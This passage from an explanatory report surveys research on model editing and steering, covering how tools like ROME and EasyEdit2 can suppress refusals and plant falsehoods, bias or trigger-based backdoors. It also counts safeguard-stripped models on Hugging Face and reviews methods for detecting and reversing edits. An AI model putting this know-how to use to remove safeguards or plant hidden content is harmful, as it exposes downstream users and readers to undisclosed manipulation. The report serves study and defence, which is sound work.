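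There is better evidence that developers read activations in production. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has also steered Claude Opus 4.6, but in the published case the steering was a test for misalignment.

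Seven of the eight demonstrations supplied with vLLM Hook only read internal values, for example to spot hallucinations or to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, and the eighth steers the model. Reading is easier to introduce in a live model because a monitoring error leaves the reply unchanged unless someone has connected the monitor to a block or a filter, whereas a steering error changes what the customer sees.

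## Why can the same tools weaken a model's safeguards?

Editing and steering methods change a model towards whatever target the user supplies, good or bad. A steering vector that makes a model more honest can usually make it less honest if the user reverses the sign of α. The formula for ROME, an editing method, takes the desired value as an input and works the same way whether or not that value is true. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, and a high score on such a test shows that a method can plant falsehoods as well as correct facts.

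A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends on its weights and activations, as its other behaviours do, and research has shown that changing these can suppress refusals. Tools that edit or steer models are therefore dual-use, meaning they can serve both helpful and harmful ends.

Pushing a model towards harmful behaviour can be harder than pushing it towards good behaviour. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used code based partly on EasyEdit to push models towards kind or harmful choices in 1,001 moral scenarios. Both worked well when they changed the weights of open-weight models. With 20 models that they classed as proprietary, they could only put the new behaviour into the prompt, and pushing towards kind choices worked much better. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful instructions, and the newer models refused more of them.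 A weight edit avoids this obstacle because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

### EasyEdit2's unsafe example

Xu and colleagues, who developed EasyEdit2, show that it can weaken a model's safeguards. They illustrate the toolkit with one example for each of six uses, including sentiment, personality and safety. In the safety example, a user asks Gemma-2-9B-it for a guide to arson. The unsteered model declines, while the steered model agrees enthusiastically, although the printed reply contains no instructions. They say they made a safe model unsafe, rather than the reverse, because most current models have already had safety training.

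A single reply can't show how often this works. Still, the same paper reports that steering raised the share of non-toxic text from Gemma-2-9B, so it documents one toolkit steering models toward both safer and less safe output.

In their ethics statement, Xu and colleagues warn that deliberately steering a model in a negative direction can produce harmful content, and they ask users to prioritise "rigorous safety inspections and ethical safeguards". The paper doesn't describe any such safeguard in the software. The software's scoring component can measure safety if the user asks, but the paper doesn't mention it blocking anything.

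A check built into the software would have no information about the user's purpose. A safety team that weakens refusals to see what a model would then do performs the same operation as someone who wants the harmful answers. Users could also delete the check, since they have the source code and run it on their own machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that users can trivially disable the filters that some developers release with open-weight models. A warning could still help well-meaning users, such as those who want JSON output and don't know that their steering vector also weakens refusals.

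### Two different harms

Someone who removes the safeguards from their own copy of a model wants the harmful answers, and any victims are other people. They have no reason to hide the change, because they are also the model's user, and they may not mind if the model gets somewhat worse at other tasks.

The other harm is deception. Suppose someone uploads a model and advertises it as better at summarising news. The claim may be true, but the uploader has also planted a few falsehoods or a political slant. Neither the people who download the model nor the readers of their summaries know about the change. The attack works only if the planted content appears when the uploader intends and the model otherwise seems normal.

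Downloading a model only from its original developer protects well against planted content, unless someone inside the company planted it. It doesn't stop people from removing the safeguards on their own copies.

### The argument that editing is a serious risk

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) state the concern most fully in *Position*. They argue that editing suits attackers, that researchers have already demonstrated harmful uses, that model-sharing sites do not prevent such misuse, and that too few people know about the problem.

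They give four reasons why editing suits attackers:

- It is accessible. The code for most methods is public, and libraries such as EasyEdit offer many of them through one interface, with examples. Youssef and colleagues say that this lets people with limited programming skill edit models for malicious purposes.
- It is cheap. MEMIT needs less than three minutes to change ten facts in a Llama model with 7 billion weights, and most methods need only one example of each new fact.
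- It is effective. On GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded in 99.8% of cases with the original question and 88.1% when the question was reworded.
- It is hard to notice. Most methods change few weights, don't slow the model down and leave most unrelated answers alone.

The point about accessibility is well founded, because the toolkits' developers advertise ease of use. The comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing. Youssef and colleagues estimate that ordinary fine-tuning needs thousands of examples to change a fact, yet FT-M, the corrected fine-tuning method in EasyEdit, can also write in a single fact. Their effectiveness figures are also too optimistic. ROME did much worse in the realistic test described earlier, often because the model didn't stop after the right answer. That matters to an attacker because a rambling reply may attract attention.

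The same tools can be used to plant falsehoods or bias, weaken safety training and install backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger. For example, a bank's model might approve any loan application that contains a certain phrase. All the examples come from research papers, so they show that such attacks are possible, not that anyone has carried them out.

The third step involves hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download a model, change it and upload the result, sometimes under a name close to the original. Youssef and colleagues point out that nobody verifies how the uploader changed the model. A verifier would have to establish that the advertised training was the only change, and testing whether the model summarises news better wouldn't show that. Casper and colleagues add that hosting sites can struggle even to find and remove models that openly break their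 rules.

Users who get a false answer caused by a planted edit will probably take it for an ordinary AI mistake. Youssef and colleagues also think that governments and companies have focused on risks from the original training. They name the EU's AI Act as an exception, because it requires measures against malicious alteration. Their survey of the law dates from early 2025.

The researchers consider people who only read or hear a model's output the most vulnerable group, because these people may not know that a model was involved. Companies that build or fine-tune models have the skills to protect themselves, but their reputations may suffer. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements and are not based on measurements.

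### How well do planted falsehoods take hold?

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) published the best-known measurements in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*. They planted two kinds of false claim in five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Some were about everyday matters, such as microchips in vaccines, and others used rare technical terms from fields such as medicine and geology. They then asked the models about each claim directly, in different words, and using another name for its subject (for instance "immunizations" instead of "vaccines"). The table shows how often the models gave the planted answer, averaged over all five.

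| Method | Everyday: direct | Everyday: reworded | Everyday: other name | Technical: direct | Technical: reworded | Technical: other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 73.6% | 48.6% | 50.4% | 65.2% | 47.6% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 60.2% | 44.6% | 48.6% | 50.6% | 36.6% | 31.6% |
| Claim in the prompt | 92.2% | 76.8% | 84.8% | 88.6% | 82.8% | 53.4% |

Before the edits, no model gave the planted answers more than 12% of the time, so the editing worked. But models repeated only about half of ROME's everyday falsehoods when the question was reworded, and they rarely repeated technical ones when the question used another name for the same thing. Results also varied widely between models. ROME's success rate on direct questions about everyday claims ranged from 45% on Alpaca 7B to 90% on Llama 3 8B.

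Putting the claim in the prompt worked best, but the claim has to be in the input every time, so it isn't passed on when someone downloads the model. Only someone who controls the prompt, such as the operator of a chat service, could use this attack.

A newer benchmark shows how far a planted claim spreads through a model's other answers. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, combined four existing datasets and ran the editing methods through EasyEdit. These are their results for ROME:

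| Model | Planted answer, direct question | Planted answer, related question | Unrelated answers unchanged | Multi-step questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.1% | 58.4% | 41.7% | 15.6% → 21.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 53.9% | 50.3% | 21.5% → 24.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.4% | 56.0% | 41.5% | 16.7% → 18.3% |

The last column comes from a separate set of questions that require the model to combine a planted fact with others. For instance, a model that places the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. ROME planted nearly all the facts in that set too, but the share of multi-step questions answered consistently with them rose by only two to five percentage points. A model edited this way will often contradict itself, which limits the damage and gives an attentive user a chance to notice.

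WISE, which keeps its edits in a side memory, did better. On Llama 3, it raised the multi-step score from 13.3% to 47.9% without changing any of the unrelated answers. However, the side memory might make the edited model harder to pass off as an ordinary model file, and WISE did poorly in the realistic test described earlier.

Plausible false edits may affect more of a model's related answers than absurd ones do. When Mao and colleagues used ROME to make changes to Llama 3 that resembled real news, such as a new head of state, the model's answers to multi-step questions matched the edit 45.6% of the time, compared with 21.0% for edits that contradicted established facts. The researchers suggest that models more readily absorb changes that fit their existing knowledge. But 76% of the news questions needed only two steps, compared with 38% of the others, so easier questions may explain part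 of the gap.

### Can one sentence make a model more prejudiced?

Chen and colleagues also planted single stereotyped sentences, for example that the poor performer in mathematics is female. They then tested Llama 3 8B with questions that don't contain enough information for an answer. If a man and a woman were late for a meeting, which of them is the secretary? The right reply is that nobody can tell, and the bias score is the percentage of replies that pick someone anyway. These are the scores in the 2026 conference version of *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, averaged over five planted sentences about gender:

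| Bias tested | No edit | ROME | Fine-tuning | Sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.8% | 86.4% | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Race | 29.6% | 51.1% | 54.1% | 29.6% |
| Religion | 68.0% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 68.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 59.9% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| Disability | 78.7% | 77.6% | 78.4% | 77.6% |

When Chen and colleagues wrote a sentence about women and mathematics into the model's weights, the score for race rose by more than 20 points. It did not rise when they put the sentence in the prompt instead. They call the effect on fairness catastrophic.

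The edit replaces the answer "unknown" with "female", which may make the model less likely to answer "unknown" to any question of this kind. This could explain part of the rise in the bias score, because every such change raises the score, whichever person the model picks. A model that guesses without grounds is still a worse model, but the score can't show whether it has become more prejudiced against particular groups. A test that counted how often the guesses followed a stereotype would distinguish more guessing from more prejudice.

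### Would anyone notice?

Chen and colleagues checked whether a planted claim shows up elsewhere by giving Llama 3 8B four standard tests before and after single edits. After ROME had planted a falsehood, the score on one set of general knowledge questions fell from 62.4% to 61.1%, and the score on the other fell from 35.8% to 35.2%. Reasoning scores hardly changed. Edits that corrected a mistake had similar effects, so the tests couldn't distinguish harmful edits from helpful ones either. The model's mathematics score of 99.6% before the edits deserves some caution, because the slightly larger Gemma 2 9B scored 82.8% on the same benchmark in the steering-detection study described earlier.

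Mao and colleagues found the same stability and also concluded that harmful edits are hard to detect. This confirmation is weaker than it appears, because their figures for planted bias in Llama 3 are evidently the same measurements as the earlier ones, matching them to the last decimal place, including the margins of error. Their own locality results also suggest the opposite, since ROME left only 41% to 50% of unrelated answers unchanged and MEMIT only 37% to 44%.

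The two findings can both be true because a general exam contains few questions near the edited fact, so it would miss damage there. EasyEdit's locality scores for ROME also fell when researchers switched to questions about the same subject as the edit. Someone who runs a standard benchmark on a downloaded model will probably see nothing wrong. Asking several questions about the affected subject might reveal the damage, but the tester would need to know which subject to ask about. These limits concern general tests, not methods built specifically to detect edits.

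All these experiments changed the weights of small models, with at most about 8 billion weights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which also applies to the newer benchmark.

### Three objections

Youssef and colleagues discuss three objections to their own position.

One objection is that editing ruins models. Some single ROME edits have made a model's output collapse, and long series of edits make models forget. Youssef and colleagues reply that improved versions of ROME avoid the collapses, and that methods of other types seem free of such side effects. The reply holds for an attacker who wants to plant one falsehood, as the stable test scores show, but not for one who wants to plant thousands. In the experiment with 1,000 successive edits described earlier, ROME, MEMIT and MEND all destroyed almost all unrelated knowledge, even though MEND belongs to one of the supposedly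 safer types. An attacker could therefore plant a few chosen claims but could not rewrite most of what a model says about the world.

Another objection is that most people use closed models such as ChatGPT, which outsiders can't edit. Youssef and colleagues answer that journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that their writing reaches many others. They add that an employee with access to the weights could edit a closed model. Open-weight models do have many users. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million monthly downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, but those are downloads of the developer's own version. Youssef and colleagues only partly answer the objection, because the danger depends on how many people use copies that strangers have altered, which they don't estimate.

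The last objection is that the risks are not new, since unedited models already show bias and state falsehoods. Youssef and colleagues reply that an edit can target a chosen subject, and that tools which look for broad patterns of bias or error may miss it. This answers part of the objection, because a falsehood chosen for its effect can do more harm than a random mistake. But the danger applies to deliberate alteration in general, not particularly to editing. Fine-tuning one layer of Llama 3 8B planted 88% of the everyday falsehoods, compared with 90% for ROME, and on two of the other four models it beat or nearly matched ROME, so attackers could still use fine-tuning if editing libraries were unavailable.

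### Why publish the tools anyway?

To judge how safe an open-weight model is, testers have to find out what others could turn it into. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that testers should examine such models after fine-tuning, steering, editing and other changes, as well as in their original form. They know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release. They also find that testers have little shared software for this work.

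Before TamperBench, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose their own tests, and outside testers often found much less resistance than the designers had reported. Shared tools make such claims easier to check. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used TamperBench, a public test suite, to test 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences. They found that every model's safeguards failed under at least one kind of alteration.

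This kind of testing can also help evaluate closed models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that the success of some internal alterations correlates with the success of prompt-based attacks held back for testing. An evaluator with access to a model's internals could therefore find signs that it is vulnerable to prompts nobody has written yet, but not learn what those prompts would be.

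Planting falsehoods can even serve as a safeguard. Casper and colleagues describe proposals to edit incorrect beliefs about dangerous procedures into a model, so that it gives useless answers to people with harmful aims. This uses the same technique as planting misinformation and has the same weaknesses. The false belief may not carry over to related questions, and the edit may damage other knowledge.

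Chen and colleagues justify publishing their work partly by arguing that the methods are already widespread and easy to use. They think attackers may have exploited these methods, though they cite no case. This is a reason to publish warnings and test results, but it doesn't settle whether researchers should make the methods even easier to use.

A toolkit probably saves a tester more work than it saves an attacker, because a tester has to try many methods on many models, while an attacker needs only one method that works on one model. Tests of an open-weight model help most before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterward, whereas the developer of a closed model can correct a weakness whenever someone finds it. Developers could run pre-release tests with private software, but outside researchers who want to check the results need tools of their own.

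Some people couldn't have run the original research code but can run a well-documented library. Any extra risk from a toolkit comes mainly from them, because skilled attackers already had the code. Neither Youssef and colleagues nor the EasyEdit2 team estimates how many such people there are.

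## How much did easier tools add to the supply of models without safeguards?

Nobody has counted the people who can remove a model's safeguards only with an easy tool. The models they make are easier to count because many are published on Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. After an automated tool for removing safeguards appeared in late 2025, people published newly altered models almost four times as fast as before. The tool explains much of that rise but perhaps not all, because applications built on altered models had begun to multiply some months earlier.

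### Counting the models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This gave 17,727 repositories, which are project pages with their files. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30% as false matches. The other 12,360 fell into four groups:

| Group | Repositories | Contents |
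|---|---|---|
| Originals | 3,471 | A model whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed or weakened |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | An altered model repackaged to run on ordinary computers |
| Merges | 547 | An altered model blended with another model |
| Datasets | 178 | Data associated with removing safeguards |

If two people remove the safeguards from the same version of Llama and publish the results, the study counts two originals. Its total therefore measures how many times people altered models, which is larger than the number of different models they started from.

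10a Labs searched GitHub for programs that include, recommend or default to an altered model. It kept 1,643 applications out of 44,705 candidates and classed 411 of the 1,643, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This label covers programs designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and programs whose content specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as "ambiguous" because they could serve good or bad purposes. The 25% figure is based on what the programs appear to be for, not on whether anyone has committed a crime with them.

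No human checked a sample of the classifications, so the error rate is unknown. A keyword search also tends to miss models whose names and descriptions don't indicate that they lack safeguards. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) call finding such models at scale the biggest barrier to studying them. They identified about 11,000 with a method that learns from connections between models. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 repositories with a keyword search, even though one of his search terms, "roleplay", can also match models with their safeguards intact.

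Journalists' totals are lower because they count only certain labels. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration is one common way of removing safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 for July, using three labels.

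### Before and after the automated tool

Before the tool appeared, removing safeguards required some knowledge of a model's internals or a suitable set of training examples. According to 10a Labs, people who worked on the internals usually used TransformerLens, so a general research library had already contributed to the supply. The study doesn't include the number of models made with TransformerLens, or any figures for EasyEdit2 or AI Steerability 360. The new tool has a narrower purpose than these libraries and requires far less expertise.

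In the 22 months before its release, people published about 89 originals a month. In the four and a half months afterwards, they published about 338 a month. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which allows a rough calculation:

- Made with the tool: 54% of 338, or about 183 a month.
- Made in other ways: 338 − 183, or about 155 a month.
- Old average: 89 a month.

Of the 249 extra models a month, about 183 were made with the tool and about 66 with other methods. Even without the models made with the tool, the monthly figure would have risen by about three quarters.

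This calculation combines figures from different periods, since only the 338 includes November and December 2025. To check it using November alone, people made 132 originals with the tool that month, or 55.5% of the total, so the total was about 238 and other methods produced about 106. That is much closer to the old average than the calculated 155.

Missing records are a bigger problem. Across the whole study, 21% of originals have no sign of how they were made, and another 17% are identified only by a general technique, not a tool. If the same 38% applied after the tool's release and all of those models were made with it, the tool's share would be 92%, and other methods would have produced only about 27 models a month, far fewer than before. This is an extreme case, but it means 155 is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

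Counting every model made with the tool also overstates what it added, because some of its users would otherwise have used TransformerLens or fine-tuning. The growth in the number of producers gives some idea of how much was new. It rose from roughly 640 when the tool appeared to more than 1,055 by early March, so over 400 people or groups published their first altered model within four and a half months. The tool's users also published more, averaging 4.6 models each, compared with 3.5 for TransformerLens users and 2.1 for people who used fine-tuning. About half of the tool's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning methods.

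New models from the large developers could also have raised the numbers. Sokhansanj found that altered models tend to arrive in waves after major open-weight releases, so many such releases that winter would have produced more altered models with or without the tool. But he also noticed that growth had slowed by the end of August 2025, so the later jump doesn't look like the continuation of a steady trend. That slowdown and the sudden start, from no models made with the tool in October to 132 in November, suggest that the tool caused a large part of the increase, though a before-and-after comparison with no control group can't give the exact share.

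The danger has probably grown less than the number of models without safeguards. Someone who already has one altered version of a small model gains little from a tenth. A tool would matter more if it shortened the time between the release of a powerful model and the first version without safeguards, but monthly totals don't measure that delay.

### Copies outlast the original

A compressed copy stores each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on many laptops. Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while all the other originals averaged fewer than two.

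Removing safeguards and making copies are mostly the work of different people. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed models. Most producers (61%) published only one model. Redistribution is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of all compressed copies. The largest, which takes requests from users, made 36% of the total.

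Deleting an original model leaves its copies in place, often under other accounts or on other sites. If a model exists in three places and each copy has an independent 10% chance of removal within a year, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. Real removals aren't independent, because one account can hold copies of hundreds of models, and closing it removes them all. For that reason, 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply chain. Closing a few large redistributors' accounts would remove many more copies than closing the same number of producers' accounts, at least until someone else compressed the originals again.

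One such account had published 936 compressed copies, the second-largest number, but Hugging Face no longer hosts its profile or models. 10a Labs writes that these models persist as copies elsewhere, which is likely given how redistribution works, but it doesn't report how many of the 936 are still available.

Removals can also be incomplete. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. The altered version's creator had marketed it for cyberattacks. In November, Stokel-Walker found another altered GLM-5.3 from the same creator still on the site, along with similar models from other people.

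The automated tool may provide a better test, because its original project closed in November 2026. The closure doesn't affect models already made with the tool, and anyone who had saved the code could still run it. Earlier that year, NPR reported that the developer was working to keep the tool available in case hosting sites took down altered models. If people keep publishing models made with it at a similar rate, that would be evidence that closing a project does little once its code has spread. A gradual decline would suggest that the tool needs regular maintenance to keep up with new models. The 10a Labs figures end eight months before the closure, so they can't show which of these happened.

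### Applications began to multiply earlier

New applications surged before the tool appeared, which suggests that a shortage of altered models had not been holding application developers back. According to 10a Labs, developers created about 30 such applications a month on GitHub in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, with growth starting to accelerate in mid-2025.

The company links this to Ollama, a program that installs ready-to-run models with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of altered models, which Ollama offers by default, powers 30% of the applications. Developers seem to have cared more about easy installation than about a wide choice of models.

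The timing suggests a link, but AI applications of every kind may have become more popular in those months. A comparison with applications built on ordinary models would show whether those built on altered models grew unusually fast.

More than half of the repositories Sokhansanj found used a format designed for home computers, yet the most downloaded models were uncompressed or lightly compressed. He counted a repository as uncompressed if it didn't mention compression, which inflates that group. Some of those downloads probably also came from people who then made compressed copies. Even so, the download figures suggest that many users don't need a ready-made small version.

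### How many people use them?

Once someone has downloaded a model, they can run it offline, and its developer cannot see what they ask. Researchers therefore rely on indirect signs of use.

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of altered models up to September 2025. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Downloads can overstate the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a rented computer may download it again each time. They can also understate it, because a company may download a model once and serve it to many customers. Hugging Face gave no download figures for about a tenth of the repositories. Downloads were even more concentrated than copies, with five accounts providing 60.6% of downloads.

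Most of the 1,643 applications seem to have small audiences. Together they have about 11,600 GitHub stars, or roughly seven each, and more than a third of those stars belong to 109 applications built on one producer's models. But star counts leave out people who use a program without visiting its GitHub page. In the 10a Labs study, 110 applications connect to the messaging service Telegram, where anyone can chat with an altered model without installing it.

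### Do the altered models really comply?

A label such as "uncensored" is only a claim, so Sokhansanj tested whether the altered models actually comply with unsafe requests. He selected 20 of them, favouring large and recent ones from each family, and five unmodified models for comparison. Each model received 50 unsafe requests, nearly all worded directly. GPT-5 judged the replies, and its verdicts on whether a model had complied matched his own in 99.7% of a sample of 300.

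The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The 80.0% comes from the October 2025 journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. 10a Labs quotes 74.1%, from the September 2025 preprint. Altered models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied as often as those with 70 billion, so safeguard removal works on models of quite different sizes.

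The requests varied widely in seriousness, and included instructions for crimes, stereotypes, misinformation and content that breaks regulations in the EU or China. Partial compliance counted as compliance. Nonsense and technical errors counted as refusal, so a broken model could look safe. The score doesn't measure whether an answer was correct or gave the user anything they couldn't have found elsewhere.

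An altered model's abilities depend on the original model, and open-weight models have improved since that test. Stokel-Walker reports that in Anthropic's September 2026 tests, GLM-5.3 exploited known weaknesses in web browsers in 12% of attempts. After Anthropic's researchers removed the model's safeguards, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. One altered copy of a model like this may matter more than hundreds of altered copies of small models from 2024.

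### Altered models as a business

The largest open-weight models need hardware that few people own. GLM-5, for instance, ran on 20 graphics processors in the speed test described earlier. Companies now sell access to altered versions of the latest models, so customers don't need the hardware or any skill in removing safeguards.

*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes Abliteration, a company founded in Palo Alto in 2025 that sells an altered version of GLM-5.3. In October 2026, it added a cheaper service based on a DeepSeek model, which it says is for "product owners and defenders" who need models with strong cybersecurity skills. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* (Wright, 2026) reports that TechCrunch journalists got the company's AI to write code for stealing passwords and to help with growing a dangerous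 pathogen. A company that runs a model on its own servers could watch for abuse, which nobody can do with downloaded copies. But Abliteration advertises that it keeps no inputs or outputs, so it would have little evidence to examine afterwards.

Venice.ai, a larger service, offers 144 models, including mainstream ones. It commissioned an altered version of a Mistral model from the creator of a popular family of altered models. 10a Labs found 73 compressed copies of this version made by volunteers, and 77 GitHub projects that use either the version or Venice's service. At least one of these projects imitates WormGPT, a chatbot for cybercriminals. Venice also sells access to a model altered with the automated tool, so the tool's output has reached people who would never run the tool themselves.

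Such services may be recent. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, in October 2025, only one of the 529 models offered was altered.

### Evidence of harm

Reports of actual misuse are scattered. The 10a Labs study describes one GitHub user who maintains two hacking tools built on an altered model, and it counts nine projects dedicated to generating malware. It doesn't trace any of these tools or projects to a victim. NPR cites one member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, but the account gives no sign that the AI provided anything useful.

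After testing GLM-5.3, Anthropic said governments and others will likely use models like it "to cause real-world harm". Anthropic sells competing closed models, though its forecast is based on concrete test results. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering models without them to everyone is a different matter.

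Models without safeguards also have legitimate uses. Security researchers want models that will help them test defences, and an expert suggested to NPR that police could use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks. No study has estimated how much of the use is legitimate and how much is criminal.

The most direct link between the automated tool and an intended crime is an exchange on a cybercrime forum. One user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended the tool. NPR's report doesn't say whether the first user took the advice or whether anyone lost money.

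## Can altered models be detected, or models made harder to alter?

Researchers can often detect a small edit if they know the editing method, and they can sometimes undo it. Safeguard removal can be harder to recognise from a model's internals. In a 2026 test, a quick scan missed two of five altered models. Training models to resist changes has mostly worked poorly in independent tests. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better, though only for some kinds of knowledge.

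### Comparing a model with the original

The simplest check is to compare the cryptographic hash of a downloaded model file with that of the developer's file. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single weight changes it. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) points out that compressing a model or converting it to another format also changes the hash, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering.

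A checker who has both the original and the altered weights can subtract one from the other. For a ROME edit, the difference is the column Λ times the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ from the earlier formula. In the Space Needle example, the row is the Space Needle's key, and the column is the change from Seattle to Paris. In a real model, the checker would still have to work out which name produces that key.

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reconstructing edited data from weight changes. Auditors could use it to confirm that an update contains only the corrections its publisher announced, and the paper suggests making auditable edits a standard compliance requirement. But if a developer edits a model to erase someone's personal details, anyone with the weights from before and after the edit may be able to recover those details.

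Subtraction helps much less if the uploader has also fine-tuned the model, because nearly every weight may then differ. Other checks don't need the original weights of the suspect model:

| What the checker has | What they can look for |
|---|---|
| Activations or output probabilities, a list of facts and some example edits | Facts that someone has edited |
| The altered weights alone | An unusually strong component added by an edit |
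| Activations on harmful and harmless prompts | Missing safety training |
| The same activations, plus those of a clean model from the same family | Safety training that differs from the original |

### Telling edited facts from original ones

A ROME edit leaves a trace because the edited model assigns an unusually high probability to the new answer. Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, trained a classifier to detect such traces in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They gave each edited model reworded questions about edited and unedited facts. For every question, they recorded the last layer's activation at the final token and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They trained the classifier, which combines many simple decision rules, on 126 facts, half of them edited.

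The table shows the classifier's F1 scores on other facts. F1 is high only if the classifier flags most of the edited facts and few unedited ones. MALMEN, like MEND, uses a trained helper network to compute weight changes.

| Editing method | GPT-J, ZsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% | 96.6% | 92.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
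| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 53.6% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% | 70.4% | 67.7% |

With equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, a rule that flagged every fact as edited would score 66.7%. Three of the scores for MEND and MALMEN are lower.

In the setting with the best score, the classifier caught 97.4% of the edited facts and wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the others. Even this error rate would produce many false alarms in practice, because most facts in a model are unedited. If a checker tested 10,000 facts of which ten were edited, it would find nearly all ten but also wrongly flag about 140 others.

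The checker also has to know the editing method and choose the facts to test. They can make example edits in the public original, so they don't need known edits in the suspect model. A classifier trained on edits to the original GPT-2 XL scored 95% on ROME edits in a fine-tuned version. When the example edits came from a different dataset, scores for ROME stayed between 83% and 91%, but one score for MALMEN fell to 6.8%. The study didn't cover fine-tuning, which attackers could use instead to plant facts.

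Someone could also plant a false claim by tampering with a user's prompt on its way to a remote model. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) describes a classifier for such cases that uses only the ten highest output probabilities, so it works without access to the model's internals as long as the service reveals those probabilities.

### Reading and reversing an edit from the weights

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes EditScope, a method that is trained to recover the planted answer from the edited matrix without a list of facts. The researchers made 600 versions of one matrix, each with a different planted fact, and put them into the model in turn. They gave the model the same five meaningless tokens each time and adjusted other weights in one layer until it produced the planted answer.

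On new ROME edits, EditScope recovered the inserted answer in 99.4% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 96.5% for Llama 3 8B and 91.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B. For types of fact missing from the training set, the Qwen figure fell to 87.5%. If an edit made the model place something in Paris, the method would recover "Paris" but not what was placed there. It was also trained on edits to the same starting model, and someone with a clean copy of that model could often subtract one set of weights from the other instead.

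To undo an edit, Youssef and colleagues split the edited matrix into simple parts:

Ŵ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part is a column u times a row vᵀ, and σ is its size, with the largest part first. ROME adds a matrix of exactly this form, and it has to be strong to override the old answer, so it tends to show up among the largest parts. If the parts have sizes 9, 3, 2 and 1 and the edit accounts for the 9, deleting that part removes the edit and keeps the rest. These are the best results for each model on 310 single edits:

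| Model | Parts deleted | Original answer restored | Planted answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The method worked less well on the newer models, where the edit is spread over more parts. The figures somewhat overstate how well it would work in practice, because they use the number of deletions that gave the best results on these same edits. Someone repairing a model couldn't choose the number that way, because they wouldn't know the original answers. The repair seems to do little damage, since the repaired Llama 3 did as well as the edited one on six standard tests.

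Deleting parts of a matrix can also reveal whether anyone has edited it. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 parts and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same text. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones, while Llama 3 gave 1.84 and 1.36. A checker would need to know how many continuations the unedited model normally gives, and these averages don't show how often an unedited matrix would be mistaken for an edited one.

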